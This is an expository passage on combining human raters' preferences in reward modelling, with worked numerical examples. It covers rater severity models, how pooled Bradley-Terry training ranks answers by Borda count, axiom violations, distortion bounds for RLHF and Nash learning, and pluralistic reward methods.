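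If all the raters make the same trade-offs, we don't need a common unit. For example, if one rater's part-worths for two attributes are 2 and 1 and another's are 6 and 3, the combined part-worths have a ratio of 2 to 1 however we weight the raters. An answer has the higher weighted sum under every choice of positive weights only if no rater considers it worse. The unit therefore affects only comparisons on which raters disagree, and those disagreements are why we wanted to combine their scales.

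Averaging weights and scores separately is a subtler mistake. Suppose rater 1 scores an answer 1 for correctness and gives correctness a weight of 3, while rater 2 scores it 3 and gives correctness a weight of 1. Its correctness is worth 3 to each of them. But the average score and average weight are both 2, which gives a value of 4. A reward model that predicts average attribute scores and then applies one set of weights can make this error whenever people who care more about an attribute also score it more strictly.

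### Correcting for strict raters

Fischer and Milfont describe standardising scores as common practice when researchers worry that people use response scales differently. The simplest version subtracts each rater's mean from her scores. This works if all raters see answers of similar quality. If one rater sees better answers, subtracting her mean removes a real difference in quality as if it were leniency.

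Models of rater severity avoid this mistake by using answers that several people have scored. Suppose raters 1 and 2 both score the same answer, and give it 8 and 5 out of 10. Rater 1 alone scores answer A at 7, and rater 2 alone scores answer B at 6. A has the higher raw score. But if rater 2 is always 3 points stricter than rater 1, rater 1 would have given B a 9, so B is better.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, does this without assuming that the points are equally spaced. It extends the Rasch model to ratings by supposing that

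log-odds of score k against score k − 1 = quality − severity − threshold k.

The model gives each answer a quality, each rater a severity, and each step on the rating scale a threshold. Suppose an answer has a quality of 2 and the threshold between "acceptable" and "good" is 1. When a rater with a severity of 0 chooses one of these two labels, she picks "good" 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.5 picks it 38% of the time. Fitting the model to many ratings gives estimates of all the qualities, severities and thresholds together, provided that the raters are linked by answers they rated in common.

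In this model, severity only shifts the zero point of a rater's scale. It cancels out when one rater compares two answers, so it matters only when different raters score different answers. More flexible versions give each rater their own thresholds, to allow for raters who avoid extreme labels, and their own slope, because some raters' scores respond more strongly to quality than others'.

Work on AI feedback in 2026 has used related models. Yazdani and colleagues estimate the difficulty of rubric items. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the boundaries between preference labels, but they fit one set of boundaries for all raters, so a cautious rater's "better" counts the same as an enthusiastic rater's. Estimating separate boundaries for each rater would correct this, if each rater judged enough of the same pairs as other raters.

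Shared thresholds for awarding grades matter even to a developer who wants only an overall order. Suppose three raters grade answer A "good", "good" and "poor", and answer B "acceptable", "acceptable" and "excellent". The median grades are "good" for A and "acceptable" for B, so A ranks higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking by median grades meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But if people may have very different thresholds, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. Median grades also give only an order, so they can't replace an interval scale in training.

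We can't tell from a severity model whether a rater who uses a narrow part of the scale is avoiding extreme scores or cares less about the differences between answers. Suppose rater 1 scores three answers 2, 6 and 10, and rater 2 scores them 4, 6 and 8. If rater 2 avoids extreme scores, we should double the differences between her scores before combining the scales. If the differences between the answers matter only half as much to her, we should leave her scores as they are. A model with a separate slope for each rater stretches her scores in both cases, because it assumes that each answer has a single quality that all raters are trying to report.

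Under the same assumption, a difference in how raters weight the attributes can be mistaken for a difference in severity. A rater who cares a lot about sources looks severe if most of the answers she scores have none. We can detect this by checking whether her severity is the same for answers with and without sources. If it isn't, she has a preference that correcting for severity would partly remove.

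Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and his colleagues introduced to survey research in 2004, offer another check on how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and short descriptions of fictional people, and differences in how they rate the descriptions reveal different uses of the scale. For AI outputs, raters could score how much an answer helped or harmed a fictional user, with the consequences spelled out. If rater 2 also compresses these scores, she is probably cautious with numbers. If she uses the full range for the fictional user but not for her own preferences, she probably cares less about the differences. This inference assumes that both raters consider the fictional user's gains and losses equally large, which is itself a comparison between people.

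## What does a reward model trained on pooled comparisons measure?

Most developers pool their raters' comparisons, putting everyone's judgements into one training set without recording who made them, and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to the whole set. They never choose a common unit for their raters, but pooling still weighs some people's preferences against other people's, mainly by how many judgements favour each side.

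Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from getting answer A instead of B, and the other 40% gain 5 from getting B instead of A, measured in a common unit. Switching everyone from A to B would raise the mean value by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. But if every rater votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward puts A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. We would get the same 0.41 from raters who were all nearly indifferent and each chose A 60% of the time.

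Errors can help here, as they did with a single rater. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and in log-odds the majority prefer A by 1 and the minority prefer B by 5. The majority then choose A only 73% of the time, and the minority almost never do. A wins 44% of all comparisons, so the pooled reward correctly favours B. If all the raters became twice as consistent, A would win 53% and the reward would wrongly favour A again, because the votes would contain less information about how strongly each rater prefers one output.

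### Why pooled training ranks by average win rate

With more than two answers, the pooled reward also depends on which other answers the raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies training data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made them. It proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

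The reason lies in the derivative of the loss. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted frequency equals the observed one. With many answers, one reward per answer usually can't match every frequency, but at the minimum the totals still match. For each answer a,

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b (share choosing a over b).

If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, both sums run over the same list of answers for every a. The left side then rises with r_a, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

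The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem also assumes a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite without changing their order.

Suppose the example has a third answer, C, and the 60% rank the answers A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A.

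| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 60% |
| B and C | 100% |

A's average win rate against the other two is 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward even though A beats both B and C in a direct vote. Pooled training shares this known weakness of Borda's rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

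B also has the higher mean value here, but only by luck. Suppose instead that the 60% would gain 9 from getting A rather than B, and the 40% would gain only 2 from getting B rather than A. The votes, and therefore the rewards, would be the same, but B would have the lower mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward can rank answers differently from their mean values even if the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair.

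The fitted reward depends on which pairs are compared as much as on who rates them. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the fitted reward puts A above B by 0.29. The raters' preferences are unchanged, and we have unlimited votes on every pair in both cases, but the fit gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often. A developer who collects extra comparisons between two promising answers can therefore reverse their order.

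Raters can exploit this too. Suppose each pair is compared equally often. If the 60% who like A pretend to rank B below C, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

### The unit hidden in the Borda count

An answer's Borda count can also be written as its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the share of all answers that she considers no better than it. So pooled training does put raters on a common scale. A rater's preference for B over A counts for more if many other answers lie between them in her ranking, however much or little she gains from getting B instead of A.

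Using percentiles is another way to fix a common unit, alongside equal ranges and equal standard deviations, and it has similar faults. Adding answers that one group ranks between A and B but the other does not gives the first group more influence. Percentiles also compress extremes. If most answers are about equally good for a rater but one would be disastrous, that answer may be only a few percentiles below the next-worst one.

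Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Pooled comparisons teach the chatbot to leave this information out, even though reading it would be only a small inconvenience for the majority and a student who needs the grant may lose much more without it.

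The rewards can rank answers in the same order as their mean values. Except with some unusual distributions, this happens when raters' deviations from each answer's mean are independent between answers and follow the same distribution, because the answer with the higher mean then wins more often. This condition is plausible if raters differ only by random errors of judgement. It fails when an answer matters a great deal to a few people, which is when strength of preference is most important. Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them.

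Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons by unidentified people don't always determine which answer has the higher mean value, so no method can reliably find it from the same data. The example above shows this, since the votes would be the same whether the gains were 1 and 5 or 9 and 2.

### Can a pooled reward go against everyone?

When the reward can take any value for each answer, and everyone prefers Y to X, Y gets the higher reward. This is because Y also beats every other answer at least as often as X does, so its average win rate is higher. But a reward model has to compute rewards from features of the text, and then it can fail to give Y the higher reward.

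Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They tested two axioms from the theory of voting:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum of the features can produce it, the rewards follow that ranking.

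They proved that Bradley-Terry training violates both, as does training with a broad class of other convex losses. Their counterexample uses six answers, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. The following example works in the same way. Two thirds of the raters care only about how informative an answer is, and the other third only about how warm it is. Each rater compares every pair of answers and makes no mistakes.

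| Answer | Informativeness | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 100 | −0.34 |
| X | 25 | 25 | 0.153 |
| Y | 25.5 | 27 | 0.151 |
| Z | 75 | 0 | 0.71 |

Everyone prefers Y to X because Y is better in both respects, but X gets the higher reward. The majority's ranking is Z, Y, X, W, and a reward for informativeness alone would reproduce it, so the fitted reward violates both axioms.

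The best-fitting reward is about 0.0095 × informativeness − 0.0034 × warmth. Warmth has a negative weight although no rater dislikes it. The raters split two to one on every pair except X and Y, so the loss is lower when the reward gaps for those pairs are similar in size. On informativeness alone, the gap from X to Z would be twice the gap from W to X. But warmth falls by 75 points from W to X and by only 25 from X to Z, so a negative weight on warmth makes the two gaps more equal. The unanimous preference for Y over X has little influence because the two have nearly the same features.

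The difference of 0.002 between X and Y would hardly affect training, but the negative weight also applies to new answers. An answer with 30 points for informativeness and 90 for warmth would get a reward of about −0.02, well below X's, although both groups would prefer it to X.

The published proof by Ge and colleagues contains one incorrect vector, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem. A more serious objection is that real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the violation can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width from two units up, if their parameters stay within suitable bounds. However, their polynomial construction needs more answers as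 the degree rises, and none of these results shows how often violations occur in practice.

Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that unanimity becomes rare with many raters. They think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which produces its own comparisons. A pooled reward could then give a higher score to the less helpful and more harmful of two answers.

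### A rule that satisfies the axioms

Ge and colleagues propose an alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers that a majority ranks below it. The rule considers only rankings that some weighted sum of the features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the answer with the highest Copeland score that any of these rankings puts first. The rule fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled. In the example, Z beats three answers, Y two, X one and W none. The ranking Z, Y, X, W is possible, so the rule chooses it.

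The rule satisfies both axioms, ranks an answer first if most raters do, and never demotes the top answer when a rater moves it up. The number of small optimisation problems it has to solve grows with the square of the number of answers. The guarantees assume that each rater's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. If that is false, the axioms can conflict with the features, so Nasipuri and colleagues allow each answer a small correction to its reward and minimise the total correction. They can't compute corrections for new answers, so they also train the weighted sum to violate the axioms less. On one set of real judgements, this training led to 16% fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training.

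Another solution is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in all directions in the space of features. In the example above, the long differences between W, X and Z outweighed the short one between X and Y. Even under these conditions, majority consistency can fail, and developers would have to design their comparisons carefully to come close to meeting them.

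For an interval scale, though, the Copeland rule is worse. It produces only an order, and any weights that reproduce this order are equally good. With the 60/40 raters it would always choose A, since it ignores how strongly anyone prefers B. The axioms protect majorities and unanimous groups, but neither takes strength of preference into account.

### How much value can comparisons lose?

A different test is to ask how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a method as

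mean utility of the best possible model / mean utility of the trained model,

in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that the trained model always achieves at least half of the mean utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ measures how consistently people choose. The best possible model must stay within the same distance of the reference model as the trained one.

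Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose κ is 4.6, so that a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time. About 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. No method can identify A from these votes. If there are many answers, a method will probably pick one of the others, which has a mean utility of 0.08 compared with A's 0.19, a loss of a factor of about 2.3. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their vote only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out.

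As people become more consistent, the worst case grows to about κ/2. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this minimum. It doesn't fit a reward at all, but looks for a model whose answers win at least half their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. The proof is short. For utilities between 0 and 1,

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ κ( L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y) ),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest mean utility. Since the Nash model wins at least half the time, the average of the left side is at least zero. So L times its mean utility is at least ℓ times the best mean utility, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ. For κ = 4.6 this is about 2.34.

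Gölz and colleagues obtain much worse bounds for ordinary RLHF. They apply equally to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. The table gives the approximate distortion for large κ:

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on departure from the reference model | Between κ and κ²/4 | κ/2 |
| With such a limit | Can grow exponentially with κ | κ/2 |
| With such a limit, and answers in a pair not drawn independently | No bound | κ/2 |

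The limit can make training favour an output with lower mean utility. Suppose that κ = 4.6 and that 96% of people value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all comparisons of A or B are with C. B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.6%, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A. C gets a much higher reward than either, but the reference model almost never gives C, and the limit prevents the trained model from giving it much more often. Training therefore moves probability from A to B, even though A's mean utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04.

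These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model. They also analyse one prompt at a time, assume that the language model can produce any probabilities within the limit, and use the same κ for everyone, which builds a common unit into the problem.

The definition also needs a common zero, because a ratio of mean utilities is not meaningful on an interval scale. In the first example, replacing each utility u with (u + 1)/2 and doubling κ would leave everyone's choice probabilities unchanged. But A's mean would be 0.59 and that of the others 0.54, so the loss would shrink from a factor of 2.3 to 1.1. The bounds are useful for comparing methods under one convention, but a distortion of 2.34 has no fixed meaning unless someone has defined zero utility for every person.

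### Rewards that represent disagreement

Several methods represent disagreement instead of reducing it to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of rewards. In one version, each response has a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, as in Thurstone's full model. In another, the model assigns probabilities to evenly spaced reward values.

They tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion the raters had used. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the judgements depended on something missing from the model's input.

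Developers can use the spread of a response's predicted scores to penalise responses that might be rated badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Predicting a distribution over evenly spaced values and scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring by the mean instead raised the rate to 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the distribution.

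But neither version recovers how strongly people prefer one answer. With normal distributions, the difference between two rewards is symmetric around its mean, so if 60% of raters choose A, the model must give A the higher mean, even if the other 40% have much more at stake. In the other version, the training loss depends only on which of two values is higher, so the comparisons don't support the even spacing.

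*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, represents disagreement among raters with several weighted reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if the functions that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer A. For the 60/40 raters, one function with weight 0.6 would score A higher and another with weight 0.4 would score B higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add functions one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error.

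The functions don't have to correspond to actual groups of people. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and also between C and D. The people who prefer A could be the same ones who prefer C, or the ones who prefer D, and we can't tell which unless votes are linked to raters. Calibration also depends only on the order of two responses, so multiplying the gap between them in the second function by a hundred would leave the set equally well calibrated.

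A developer who trains a separate language model on each function must still decide which one answers a user. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, letting the user choose, or picking a model at random according to the weights. Picking at random gives every view a share of the answers, but it doesn't maximise mean value. With the 60/40 raters, it gives B 40% of the time, which raises the mean by 0.56 compared with always giving A, while always giving B would raise it by 1.4.

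Setting margins by how much raters disagree is a simpler option, because it keeps a single reward. A margin makes training push for a larger gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected response. For a pair on which raters split 60 to 40, a margin of 1 in every comparison would raise the best-fitting gap from 0.41 to about 0.73, which turns a narrow majority into a large difference in reward. If the developer instead estimates the disagreement on each pair and uses a margin near zero where raters are split, the gap stays near 0.41, while pairs on which they agree get larger gaps. But the margin applies equally to votes for either response, so the majority's choice still gets the higher reward. And if raters unanimously reject both a dangerous answer and a misspelt one, the two get the same margin.

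### When can strength be recovered?

If users can receive different answers, a developer can often avoid weighing one group's preferences against another's. When the 60% who prefer A get A and the 40% who prefer B get B, everyone gets the answer they prefer, whether the minority's gain is 5 or 0.5.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups the developer defines in advance, such as users with certain account settings. One person may belong to several groups, so the developer can't simply train a separate model for each. The method learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, gives every group the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches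 1, meaning the group loses almost nothing.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the test had only four options and they simulated the comparisons from the ratings, using the same choice model that their proof assumes.

Grouping doesn't recover preference strength either. It helps by making strength matter less, but the original problem remains within any group whose members disagree. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data.

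A reward fitted to one person's comparisons can recover how strongly she prefers one answer to another, if she makes many comparisons and her errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. This is enough to choose answers for her, but adding her rewards to another person's still requires a common unit. Personal rewards also don't settle questions that need one decision for everyone, such as whether a model should explain how to make a dangerous chemical. They need far more data per person than data sets such as PRISM contain.

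Developers who want a single reward that follows mean value have to ask raters how much they value the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the mean for each answer, even when the training data don't show who gave which number. If the 60/40 raters report their gains accurately, the fitted gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so B gets the higher reward. Whitfill and Slocum train a reward model this way, using the amounts that labellers would pay.

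Adding up how much each rater gains, instead of counting votes, makes the result more sensitive to exaggeration. Suppose there are ten raters, six who gain 1 from A and four who gain 5 from B. If one of the six claims that A is worth 20 to her, the average moves from 1.4 in favour of B to 0.5 in favour of A. In a vote, she could not have had more influence than anyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, a concern that applies even when everyone is honest.
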